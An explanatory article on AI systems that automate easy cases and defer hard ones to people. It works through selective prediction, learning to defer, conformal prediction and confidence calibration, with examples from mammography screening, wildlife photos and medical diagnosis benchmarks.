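# Automating the Easy Cases and Leaving the Hard Ones to People: Does It Make AI Safer?

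## What does it mean to automate the easy cases and hand over the rest?

An AI system that makes too many mistakes to run on its own can still do part of a job. Its operators let it act on the cases it handles well, and they pass the others to a person or leave them unanswered. Hospitals, carmakers, social media companies and builders of AI agents use some version of this arrangement. It is meant to be safe because a machine that acts only where it is reliable should do little harm, and people can deal with the rest.

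Breast-cancer screening is one example. In Germany's national programme, two radiologists independently read every woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), most of which are normal. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving software part of an individual radiologist's share. The software scores each examination for signs of cancer. Examinations with very low scores count as normal, and the radiologist need not look at them. Those with very high scores count as suspicious, and the radiologist reads the rest.

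On images from two screening sites not used in its training, the software alone did worse than the average radiologist. It caught 84.6% of the cancers, against the radiologist's 87.2%, and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, against 93.4%. But when the software decided only the cases it could classify with high confidence and the radiologist read the rest, the two together caught 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. In this arrangement, the software correctly cleared 63% of all examinations.

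This attractive result comes from a simulation paid for by Vara, the company behind the software. Leibig and colleagues combined the software's scores with decisions that radiologists had already made in ordinary practice, without any software. This assumes that a radiologist who receives only the doubtful images reads them just as before. The researchers also counted only cancers that screening had found, so a tumour that both original readers missed could not count as a miss for the radiologists or the software.

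### Three ways of narrowing the machine's work

The mammography software declines to answer on individual inputs, which researchers call selective prediction. The model answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, meaning it gives no answer, and if the case then goes to a person, the system defers. People choose the threshold in advance, and the software applies it to each case. Leibig and colleagues compared thresholds on a validation set, which is a set of images kept out of training, and picked a pair that raised the radiologist's detection of cancer without reducing the number of healthy women cleared.

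The supply of human labour can also affect which cases are handed over. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system that looks for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They capped the share of images that people would have to review at 1%, and searched for the band of scores in which deferring to a person would raise accuracy most within that cap. Under such a cap, some images go without human review because reviewers are scarce, whether or not the model's confidence is high.

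*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates two reasons for a model to decline a case. The case may be ambiguous, either because the available information does not settle the answer or because the model is too simple to capture the pattern. More training data will often not help with either problem. Or the case may be novel, unlike anything in the training data, as when a broken sensor sends garbage. A model can be confidently wrong about a novel case, so engineers sometimes add a separate filter that checks only whether an input resembles the training data before passing it to the model.

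Neither reason concerns the person who receives the case. The cases on which a system is likely to fail, its hard tail, may not be hard for a human. In the Serengeti data, the model was right on 97.2% of images and an individual volunteer on 96.1%. Their mistakes fell mostly on different images, so always picking the better of the two answers would have given 99.4% accuracy. In a method called learning to defer, developers try to exploit this difference by training the system to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right, rather than whenever the model is in doubt.

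Carmakers draw their line much earlier, before the first case arrives. An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which it is meant to drive. Software has a similar arrangement called a scoped agent, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps, using other software as tools) that its operators restrict to a set list of tasks, tools and permissions. In both, designers define the boundary in advance by circumstances, regardless of how confident the machine is. A regulator can read and check such a boundary, but it is crude. For example, a dry street at noon may lie well inside a car's domain and still contain a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Conditions also change during a journey, so a car that meets fog it was not designed for needs a fallback, such as a stable stop, which engineers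 call a minimal risk condition.

In triage, people still see every case, and the machine's sorting affects how much effort they spend on each. An approach like Leibig's took this form when it went into live screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, and radiologists read those too. Among radiologists using the software, the median reading took 16 seconds for an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds for one without a tag, and 99 seconds for one marked as highly suspicious. Part of that gap must come from the images themselves, since a plainly normal mammogram is quick to read with or without a tag. But the study gives a fair picture of who separates the easy cases from the hard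 ones in triage. The developers set the thresholds beforehand, and then each radiologist decides, image by image, how far to rely on them.

A quick look can catch cancers that would be missed with no look at all. In the group with software support, radiologists and their colleagues found 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged normal. If the tag had been final, nobody would have found those 20 at that screening. Eisemann and colleagues only calculated what would happen if no radiologist read the normal-tagged images. A report that software "handled" more than half of a hospital's mammograms could mean that radiologists looked at those images quickly or not at all, so it is worth finding out which.

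### What becomes of a declined case

When a machine declines a case, an expert may take it. Most people have this arrangement in mind, and it matches the mammography example, where trained radiologists read the images before the software was introduced and still read the doubtful ones.

The case may instead go to someone less equipped to handle it. Bondi and colleagues gave their deferred wildlife photographs to 198 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online research, after a short introduction and ten practice images. That preparation is probably enough for spotting a distant antelope, but it would not be enough for dealing with a legal threat or a skidding car. Even a specialist who has only a minute to decide and hasn't seen what led up to the case may do worse than a junior colleague who has followed it from the start.

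Sometimes nobody takes over the cases a model declines. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, had such uses partly in mind when they wrote of applications that "can afford partial coverage". A program that sorts holiday photographs can leave a few unsorted without harming anyone. But if a chatbot declines a question about chest pain, the person who asked may look elsewhere, guess, or do nothing. Whether declining is safe depends on what happens when a question goes unanswered, which the model's accuracy on the questions it did answer doesn't measure.

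### Coverage, selective risk and total risk

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system handles itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Total risk is the expected harm over all cases, including those it hands over to people.

Take ten cases. A model that has to answer all of them gets seven right and three wrong. Its operators now set a threshold, and the model answers seven and declines three. Among the seven it makes one mistake. The three declined cases are two that it would have got wrong and one that it would have got right, because no threshold sorts perfectly. Coverage is 70%. Selective risk is one in seven, about 14%, where the error rate used to be 30%. And the total risk? If every mistake does the same harm, it is enough to count:

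| What happens to the three declined cases | Harm from the seven kept | Harm from the three declined | Total for ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert gets all three right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A hurried or untrained person gets one right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nobody takes them, and no answer is as bad as a wrong one | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Nobody takes them, and no answer does no harm | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Selective risk is one in seven in every row, but total risk ranges from one to four, compared with three when the model answers everything. Handing cases to a hurried person therefore does not reduce total risk, and leaving urgent cases unanswered is worse than letting the model guess.

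It also matters how the system compares with whoever did the job before. If an expert used to handle all ten cases and made one mistake, then even the first row is no safer than the old way of working. It does spare the expert seven cases, and that saving of labour may be well worth having. Hendrickx and colleagues name three benefits of letting a model decline cases: better performance on the cases it keeps, more trust from users, and time saved. They do not list a lower total risk, and these three benefits do not imply one.

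### From bank checks to control rooms

The theory began with machines that engineers were building in the 1950s to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. Smudged printing caused misreadings. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated refusing to read a character as one of the machine's possible decisions. The designer assigns a penalty to every outcome, normally much larger for a misreading than for a rejection, and smallest for a correct reading. Different misreadings can have different penalties, since mistaking a four for an asterisk may matter less than mistaking it for a nine. The machine then chooses the decision with the lowest expected penalty.

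Chow returned to the subject at IBM in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), where the rejected characters go to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". Chow also pointed out that the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly. The first errors can be removed with few rejections, but removing the last few takes a great many.

Both papers represent the human inspector only as a constant, the penalty for a rejection, which the designer sets at the start. This is reasonable for checks, because a clerk can usually read a smudged seven in a few seconds. It is much less reasonable when the penalty should depend on who receives the case, how tired that person is and what else is waiting.

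El-Yaniv and Wiener took up this line of work in 2010 under the name selective classification, and gave exact definitions of coverage and risk so that a designer could trade one against the other. They defined risk as the average loss on accepted cases only, so, as they observe, a classifier can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting everything. They also asked how much coverage a system can keep if it must never err, supposing that one of the candidate rules it considers is perfect. If the list of candidate rules is finite, the system can accept a case only when all the rules that fit the training data agree on it, and the share of rejected cases shrinks towards zero as the data grow. If the list is unlimited, in the worst case the system must reject everything.

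In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) warned about the work that automation leaves to people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that a designer who wants to remove the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting the person who must do them. Taking away the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder, partly because skills fade without use.

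### Two expectations about the people who get the hard cases

Opinions differ on how this affects the people who handle the remaining cases. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a systematic review, takes a hopeful view that is common in medicine. If software takes over normal mammograms, radiologists can concentrate on complex or ambiguous ones, and may suffer less burnout. This is plausible, because someone who reads hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal, can easily lose concentration, and many screening programmes are short of radiologists. But the review's supporting figures concern workload. In one earlier review that it cites, AI systems correctly identified between 17% and 91% of normal mammograms. Such figures measure how much reading software might remove, not whether radiologists read the remaining mammograms better.

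Sceptics argue that handing over the hard cases takes risk out of the machine's statistics but leaves it with other people. Part of this is true by definition, since selective risk omits the declined cases. The rest is empirical. Employers may use the saved hours to cut staff, so that no one gets more time for a hard case. A day of only hard cases may wear people down. And people may decide differently once they know that a machine has declined. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this last claim in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*. (Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.) Clinicians who learned that an AI system had withheld its prediction more often failed to treat a condition that needed treatment.

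Both views make predictions about how well people handle the cases that reach them, but most evaluations of selective prediction cannot test either one. Leibig and colleagues' simulation is typical. It used decisions the radiologists had made when they read every image, so it could not show whether the software would leave them more attention for the difficult images or tire them.

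## When does handing over the hard cases lower total risk?

Handing a case to a person lowers total risk if the person is less likely than the machine to get it wrong, by enough to outweigh the person's time and any delay. A hospital or a bank could check this condition with a few short formulas.

### From selective risk to total risk

Coverage (cases answered ÷ all cases) and selective risk (wrong answers ÷ cases answered) both depend on where the operators set the confidence threshold. Raising it lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too, provided that answers with low confidence scores are more likely to be wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold. It shows what share of cases the system must hand to people to reach a given error rate on the rest.

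Chow's rule, which comes from early research on machines that read printed characters, determines a point on that curve. Suppose a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and declining a case has a fixed penalty *d*. If the machine's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, which is also the chance of error. The machine should therefore decline whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *d*. If *d* is 0.1, it declines every case on which its chance of error is above 10%. With only two possible answers, the better guess is wrong at most half the time, so the machine never declines if *d* is 0.5 or more.

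To see how the whole arrangement performs, we need people's mistakes as a separate quantity instead of a part of *d*:

total risk = coverage × machine's error rate on the cases it keeps + (1 − coverage) × people's error rate on the cases deferred to them

A hypothetical machine sorts 1,000 cases perfectly into 800 easy and 200 hard ones, though real confidence scores sort less cleanly. The machine gets 1% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones wrong, while people get 3% and 12% wrong. Working alone, the machine makes 8 + 40 = 48 errors, and people make 24 + 24 = 48. If the machine takes the easy cases and people take the hard ones, the total falls to 8 + 24 = 32.

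But the handover itself may make people worse at the hard cases, for example because they get less context or less practice. If their error rate on those cases rises from 12% to 25%, they make 50 errors instead of 24, and the split makes 58, ten more than either would make alone. The total also depends on how much the operators hand over:

| Coverage | Who gets what | Selective risk | Total errors if people miss 12% of hard cases | Total errors if people miss 25% of hard cases |
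|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Machine takes everything | 4.8% | 48 | 48 |
| 90% | People take half the hard cases | 3.1% | 40 | 53 |
| 80% | People take all the hard cases | 1.0% | 32 | 58 |
| 40% | People take all the hard cases and half the easy ones | 1.0% | 40 | 66 |

At 80% coverage, the machine's selective risk is 1% whether the arrangement makes 32 errors or 58. If a developer reports only selective risk, readers can't tell which total occurred. The last row shows what happens when the machine hands over too many cases. Selective risk stays at 1%, but total errors rise because people now handle easy cases that the machine does better.

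The break-even point is a human error rate of 20% on the hard cases. Compared with the machine working alone, this is obvious, since 20% is the machine's own error rate on those cases. Compared with people working alone, the margin comes from the easy cases. The machine saves 16 errors there, so people can make up to 16 more errors on the 200 hard cases, or 8 percentage points more, before the saving is gone. In general, for a split that replaces people working alone:

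break-even human error rate on hard cases = people's old error rate on hard cases + [coverage ÷ (1 − coverage)] × (people's error rate on easy cases − machine's error rate on easy cases)

In the example, that is 12% + 4 × 2% = 20%. If the machine only matches people on the easy cases, the last bracket is zero and there is no margin. The machine still saves labour, but total risk rises if people get even slightly worse at the hard cases.

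### Unequal harms and the cost of waiting

The example counts every mistake equally, but a missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) assigns separate penalties to a miss, a false alarm and a human review. Let *q* be the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. The average penalty for clearing it is *q* × the penalty for a miss, and the average penalty for blocking it is (1 − *q*) × the penalty for a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a machine that has to either clear or block the transaction should block it once *q* passes 1/11, or about 9%.

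Unequal harms also change which cases should go to a person. Suppose a reviewer never errs and each review costs 0.3 times as much as a false alarm. If misses and false alarms do equal harm, the machine should defer when *q* is between 30% and 70%. If a miss is ten times as bad, it should defer when *q* is between 3% and 70%. A transaction with a 5% chance of fraud would pass automatically if the harms were equal, but should go to a reviewer if a miss is ten times as bad.

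In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) show that when errors in either direction do equal harm and reviewers can look at only a limited number of cases, they should get those with probabilities nearest to 50%. This conclusion depends heavily on the paper's stated assumption that the reviewer is perfect. A case may be at 50% because the evidence that would settle it is missing, and then a person looking at the same evidence may do no better than guessing. On average, a perfect reviewer would prevent half an error on such a case, while one who can only guess would prevent none.

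Singh and colleagues allow for fallible reviewers by adding the expected harm of their mistakes to the cost of a review. However, their formula for the break-even cost of a review assumes a perfect reviewer. It divides the harm that deferral removes from the machine's decisions by the number of cases deferred. In the worked example, deferral removes 40 machine errors across 200 cases, so the break-even cost is 0.2 errors per review. If reviewers get 12% of those cases wrong, they make 24 errors, which leaves a net reduction of 16 and lowers the break-even cost to 0.08. If they get 25% wrong, they make 50 errors, more than deferral removes, so deferral does harm even when reviews cost nothing.

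Waiting adds another cost to each deferred case:

total harm = coverage × machine's error rate × harm per machine error + (1 − coverage) × (people's error rate × harm per human error + cost of review + cost of delay)

Compared with letting the machine decide everything, deferring a case in the example is worthwhile only if the added labour and delay count for less than 0.08 errors. The benefit is gone if waiting does as much harm as a wrong answer in one deferred case out of twelve, even if the reviewers work for nothing. If people used to handle every case, though, every case already waited for a person, and automating the easy ones may shorten the queue. Delay matters little for a routine mammogram that a radiologist reads tomorrow instead of today, but it may be the largest drawback of deferring when a driverless car has stopped in traffic.

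### Sending each case to whoever is better at it

Chow's rule uses the same *d* for every case, as if people were equally good at all of them. Suppose a doctor has time for only one of two images. On image A, the machine has a 20% chance of error and the doctor 30%. On image B, the machine has a 10% chance of error and the doctor 2%. A system that defers whatever the machine is least sure of sends image A to the doctor, and the expected number of errors is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. That is worse than leaving both images to the machine, which gives 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Sending image B instead gives 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22.

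Learning to defer builds this comparison into the system's training. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for the standard form of the method. It treats every person or model that could answer as an "expert", and adds the harm from the expert's mistakes to a fee for consulting them. A component called a router picks the expert for each case. The best possible router picks the one with the lowest expected total, given the input.

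Developers cannot easily train a router by minimising that cost directly, because the cost jumps whenever the router switches experts, and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. They instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. In the version that Montreuil and colleagues trace to Mozannar and Sontag, the router learns to classify cases by who should answer them. For each training case, training pushes the router's scores towards the experts with lower costs by giving them larger weights. Montreuil and colleagues prove that as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the router's decisions approach the best possible ones.

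The mathematics treats each expert as a fixed function of the input, so the same radiologist always gives the same answer for the same image, however many other images are waiting and whatever the radiologist knows about the machine. The standard method also assumes that the information each expert receives is fixed. Montreuil and colleagues relax this second assumption by letting the system choose extra material to send with a case. An expert who does worse unaided can then be the best choice if a particular document improves their answers enough to outweigh the penalty for fetching it.

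Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested the case-by-case comparison on photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage from high blood sugar that can lead to blindness, and to decide which patients need a specialist. Each test image had grades from several doctors working independently, and a final grade that doctors had agreed on through discussion, which the researchers used as the right answer.

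The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's was 4%, but on about 5% of the images the doctors were less likely to err. Raghu and colleagues trained two more neural networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the algorithm's. They ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions and gave the algorithm those on which it had the largest advantage. The best split had an error rate of roughly 3.5%, lower than that of automating every case.

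Ranking the images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the algorithm, but by less. Ranking them by the true difference in error rates did much better than either method. Nobody could do that in practice without knowing the right answers beforehand, but the result suggests that better predictions of who will err could improve a system a lot.

Part of the improvement came from redistributing the doctors' time. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' readings fixed, so if the algorithm took half the images, each remaining image got twice as many readings, and the majority decided. A hospital would get this benefit only if it spent the saved hours on the hard images. If it cut staff instead, it would keep only the benefit of better matching images to the algorithm or the doctors.

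Raghu and colleagues also consider planners who count a machine's error as worse than a person's, perhaps because machine errors are harder to notice and correct. In the worked example, the split beats people working alone until a machine error counts three times as much as a human one, when the split's weighted total (3 × 8 + 24) reaches the 48 for people alone. On the eye images, the researchers could pick out a group on which the algorithm made no errors. This group contained 35% of the images when they sorted by uncertainty and 44% when they used the two error predictors. If the machine never errs on a group of cases, the extra weight makes no difference and automating that group is safe. But a finite test set cannot establish an error rate of zero, especially for kinds of images it does not contain.

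### Are people better at the hard cases?

In the worked example, people beat the machine on the hard cases by 12% to 20%, but a recent study of medical diagnosis found the opposite. Microsoft published the study in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It tested MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who question a patient and order tests step by step. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. General physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical cases, from a database of US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

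*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes how the simulation works. The physician or the AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the file does not mention, this model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong choice. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, using a scale that physicians wrote. Doctors who checked 508 of the released findings flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed that none of the eight gave away the diagnosis.

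Physicians with references were wrong on 64% of the journal cases. If that rate held for each case, then under Chow's rule, the system would defer to them only when its own chance of error was above 64%. With a threshold of 30%, it would also hand over cases on which it had a 40% chance of error, raising the risk on those cases to 64%. For the emergency cases, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 53%.

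The averages do not show whether physicians would solve the 17% of journal cases that the system got wrong. If they solved 36% of those too, and the system handed over exactly those cases, the combined score would rise from 83% to about 89%. But the same features may make a case hard for both physicians and the system. Montreuil and colleagues give an example of two experts who each err on 20% of cases overall. The second errs on 10% of the cases that the first gets right and on 60% of those that the first gets wrong, so the 20% average greatly understates the second expert's error rate on the latter.

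The choice of physicians also limits the comparison. In the 2025 version, 17 of the 21 were primary care doctors and the other four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that such doctors might refer complex cases to specialists. So the results are evidence against handing the hardest cases to a lone generalist. They don't show how well a specialist or a hospital team would do, and a well-run hospital would probably send such cases to one of those.

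The simulation leaves out other parts of medical practice. Everything reaches the physician as text, so nobody sees or examines the patient. None of the journal cases involves a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. The researchers next plan to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test how well the system sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

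Another *Science* study, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same hospital, included actual emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model in the study matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and care decisions. The researchers graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. Using real cases addresses the objection that the journal's puzzles are unusual, though the hospital had already treated these patients. In diagnosis, at least, it is no longer safe to assume that a case that is hard for the AI will be easier for the doctor who receives it.

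### Calculating the gain from stored answers

Researchers who report gains from splitting the work often haven't observed anyone working that way. Like Leibig and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues used stored answers. When their method assigned an image to doctors, they drew grades at random from those on file. Muric and Minton used no human answers. They generated 10,000 artificial scores at a time, tried 900 pairs of thresholds, repeated each trial 100 times, and counted every reviewed case as correct.

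One reason for relying on stored answers is that the usual methods for training these systems need every expert's answer to every training case, as *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) explains. To train a router that chooses among three radiologists, a hospital would need all three to read each training image, including those that the finished system would never send them. It is much cheaper to use an archive of images that several doctors have already read. DeSalvo and colleagues designed a method that consults at most one expert per training case, and it matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the consultations. Even with this method, the experts give their answers before the system starts handing them cases.

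Researchers can also use the machine's and doctors' stored answers to calculate the total error for hundreds of thresholds in moments. Testing each threshold live would require doctors to read the images again and, if the results guided treatment, would expose patients to untried arrangements.

All these calculations assume that people would give the same answers after a handover as they gave before. A simulation of the worked example would use the 12% human error rate from the archive and produce 32 errors, even if the handover had raised the hospital's actual rate to 25%. The simulation could also overestimate errors if people used the saved time to examine hard cases more carefully.

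A small rise in people's error rate on the hard cases can cancel the benefit of handing those cases over. In Raghu and colleagues' study, the best split of images between doctors and the algorithm improved on the algorithm alone by about half a percentage point across all images. If doctors had handled 30% of the images, a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in their error rate on those images would have cancelled the gain.

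## Can a system tell which cases are hard?

No real system separates easy cases from hard ones perfectly. Confidence scores sort familiar cases well enough to be useful, but they do much worse on unfamiliar ones, where a system can be badly wrong and still have a high confidence score.

### Where confidence scores come from

A neural network that classifies photographs first computes a raw number for each possible label. A formula called softmax then turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. If the numbers for "lion", "zebra" and "buffalo" are 4, 2 and 1, the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The simplest confidence score is the largest share, here 84%.

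Nothing in the formula makes that figure the chance that the answer is right. Doubling all three raw numbers leaves "lion" on top but raises its share from 84% to 98%. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, show that such changes of scale also affect how well softmax scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They recommend scores based on the raw numbers themselves, such as the gap between the highest and the second highest.

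Engineers can also build an ensemble by training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their outputs. Suppose three networks assign a 95% probability to "lion" and two assign 95% to "zebra". The average for "lion" is only 59%, so the disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence even though each network's confidence is high.

Another option is a rejector, a separate component trained on examples to predict when the classifier tends to err. The evidence for rejectors is mixed. Liang and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who found that scores learned in training did no better than the plain softmax score. But Raghu and colleagues trained error predictors on the photographs of the eye that did better than the algorithm's own uncertainty.

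People can ask a language model how confident it is. They can also ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, because disagreement is a sign that it is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is weaker evidence, because the model can repeat the same mistake. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on an asthma emergency. When the model had to pick one of four letters for how urgently the patient needed care, it picked too low a level all 25 times. When it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. A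 check for consistency would have passed both sets of answers.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

None of these scores has a guarantee about error rates. Conformal prediction adds one to any model that scores the possible labels, and it outputs a set of labels instead of a single label.

Suppose a bank wants the set to include the right label 90% of the time. It sets aside some transactions whose true labels it knows and records how far the model's probability for each true label fell short of 100%. It then finds the shortfall that 90% of these transactions do not exceed, with a small correction for their limited number. If this cutoff is 70 points, the set for a new transaction includes every label the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model puts the chance of fraud at 10%, the set contains only "legitimate", and the system acts on it. If the model puts it at 35%,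 the set contains both labels, and the system defers. The system also defers if the set is empty, which can happen when a case resembles nothing in the calibration data.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time, averaged over all cases, provided that the new cases come from the same source as the ones the bank set aside. This holds even for a poor model, which produces more sets with two labels.

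But the guarantee does not hold separately for the cases that the system keeps. Suppose that half of 1,000 transactions get both labels. Those 500 sets can't be wrong, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the other 500, on which the system acts. Its selective risk would then be 20%, and the 90% guarantee would still hold.

Conformal prediction's guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of case. Singh and colleagues tested the method, which gives a set of possible labels for each case, on 15 datasets in which one class was much rarer than the other. The target was for 90% of the sets to contain the true label, but only 30.5% did on average for the rare cases. In data on heavy trucks, 1.7% of the records involved a failure of one component. A system can reach 90% overall by covering 92% of the other records, even if it misses every failure. With one family of models, the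 sets contained the true label for fewer than 1% of the failures.

The remedy, calculating a separate cutoff for each class, raised the average for rare cases to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases the system deferred from 12.5% to 38.3%. An operator who wants this protection for the rare class therefore needs about three times as much human review.

### How far real scores fall short of a perfect ranking

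*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every case the model gets right above every case it gets wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, the ideal system could handle 80% of cases without error. If it handled 90%, it would have to include some errors, and its accuracy would be 80 ÷ 90, or about 89%. The selective classification gap is the difference between the ideal system's accuracy and a real system's accuracy when both handle the same share of cases.

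Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five quantities:

- **Noise in the data.** Some inputs do not determine the answer, so no score can sort them perfectly.
- **A limited model.** The model may be too simple to learn the pattern.
- **Ranking error.** The score puts cases the model is likely to get wrong above cases it is likely to get right.
- **Small samples.** Operators estimate accuracy and set thresholds on a limited number of cases.
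- **Practical slack.** Training may stop short of the best solution, or the cases in use may differ from those in training.

In experiments on standard image collections, smaller networks had larger gaps than bigger ones, and accuracy at a given coverage was lower on images that human labellers disagreed about.

A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence, and on the matching share at every other level. Developers often calibrate a model after training, usually by dividing all its raw scores by the same constant. Rabanser and Papernot's most useful finding for practitioners is that this made the percentages more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged, because it hardly alters the order of the cases. If a model gives one image 99% and another 95%, and the adjustment turns these into 85% and 70%, the model still declines the second image first.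 Averaging five networks does change the order, and it narrowed the gap more than any other method they compared.

Calibration still matters to an operator who uses Chow's rule, which compares the machine's chance of error with a fixed penalty. If the machine reports a 5% chance of error and the true chance is 20%, the machine will keep cases it should hand over to a person.

Developers can at least look for ranking error by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence score does, the score doesn't capture all the available information.

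### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

Liang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. The first happens on inputs like those in the training data. The second happens because the true label is not on the model's list. If the wildlife classifier receives a photograph of a motorcycle, softmax still divides 100% among "lion", "zebra" and "buffalo". With raw numbers of 6, 1 and 0, "lion" gets 99%. The third happens when the true label is on the list but the input looks different from the training examples, for instance because it comes from another hospital's scanner.

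Unfamiliar inputs would be less of a problem if they reliably lowered the score, because the system would then hand over more cases as it made more mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with photographs that had artificial corruptions of increasing severity, and with a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. As the inputs moved further from the training data, the models made more mistakes and their scores got worse at picking out those mistakes, which widened the gap to the perfect ranking.

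Change over time can have the same effect. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the threshold always improves accuracy on the remaining cases only if no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it. If a system is right on 95% of cases that score between 80 and 90, but on only 85% of those above 90, then raising the threshold from 80 to 90 removes the more accurate group and lowers accuracy on the remaining cases to 85%.

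Doku tested this condition on film recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage. Using the number of past observations as a simple confidence score worked well when the difficulty was a lack of data, as with a new customer. It failed on film ratings when the test ratings came later than the training ratings. Someone who rated hundreds of films years ago gets a high score, but those ratings may no longer reflect what they like. In that test, raising the confidence threshold lowered accuracy as often as declining cases at random did. Scores based on disagreement within an ensemble of models, or on how recent the data were, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

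A few confident mistakes can cancel the benefit of deferring. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the machine makes 8 errors on 800 easy cases and people make 24 on 200 hard ones, for a total of 32. But if 20 of the hard cases are unfamiliar, and the machine keeps them with high confidence and gets them all wrong, it makes 28 errors, and people make about 22 on the other 180 hard cases. The total is then about 50, slightly more than the 48 that people would make if they handled everything.

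Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the machine's 28 errors would remain, because cases that the machine misjudges with confidence do not reach a reviewer. Such a case might be an unusual tumour, or a stopped school bus that a robotaxi drives past.

### Language models that answer anyway

Language models receive many questions that have no good answer as they stand. A dog owner may ask how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram without saying what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary details, and others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting information needed to solve mathematics and science problems.

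A response counted as an abstention if it expressed doubt, pointed out what was missing or declined to answer. Another language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

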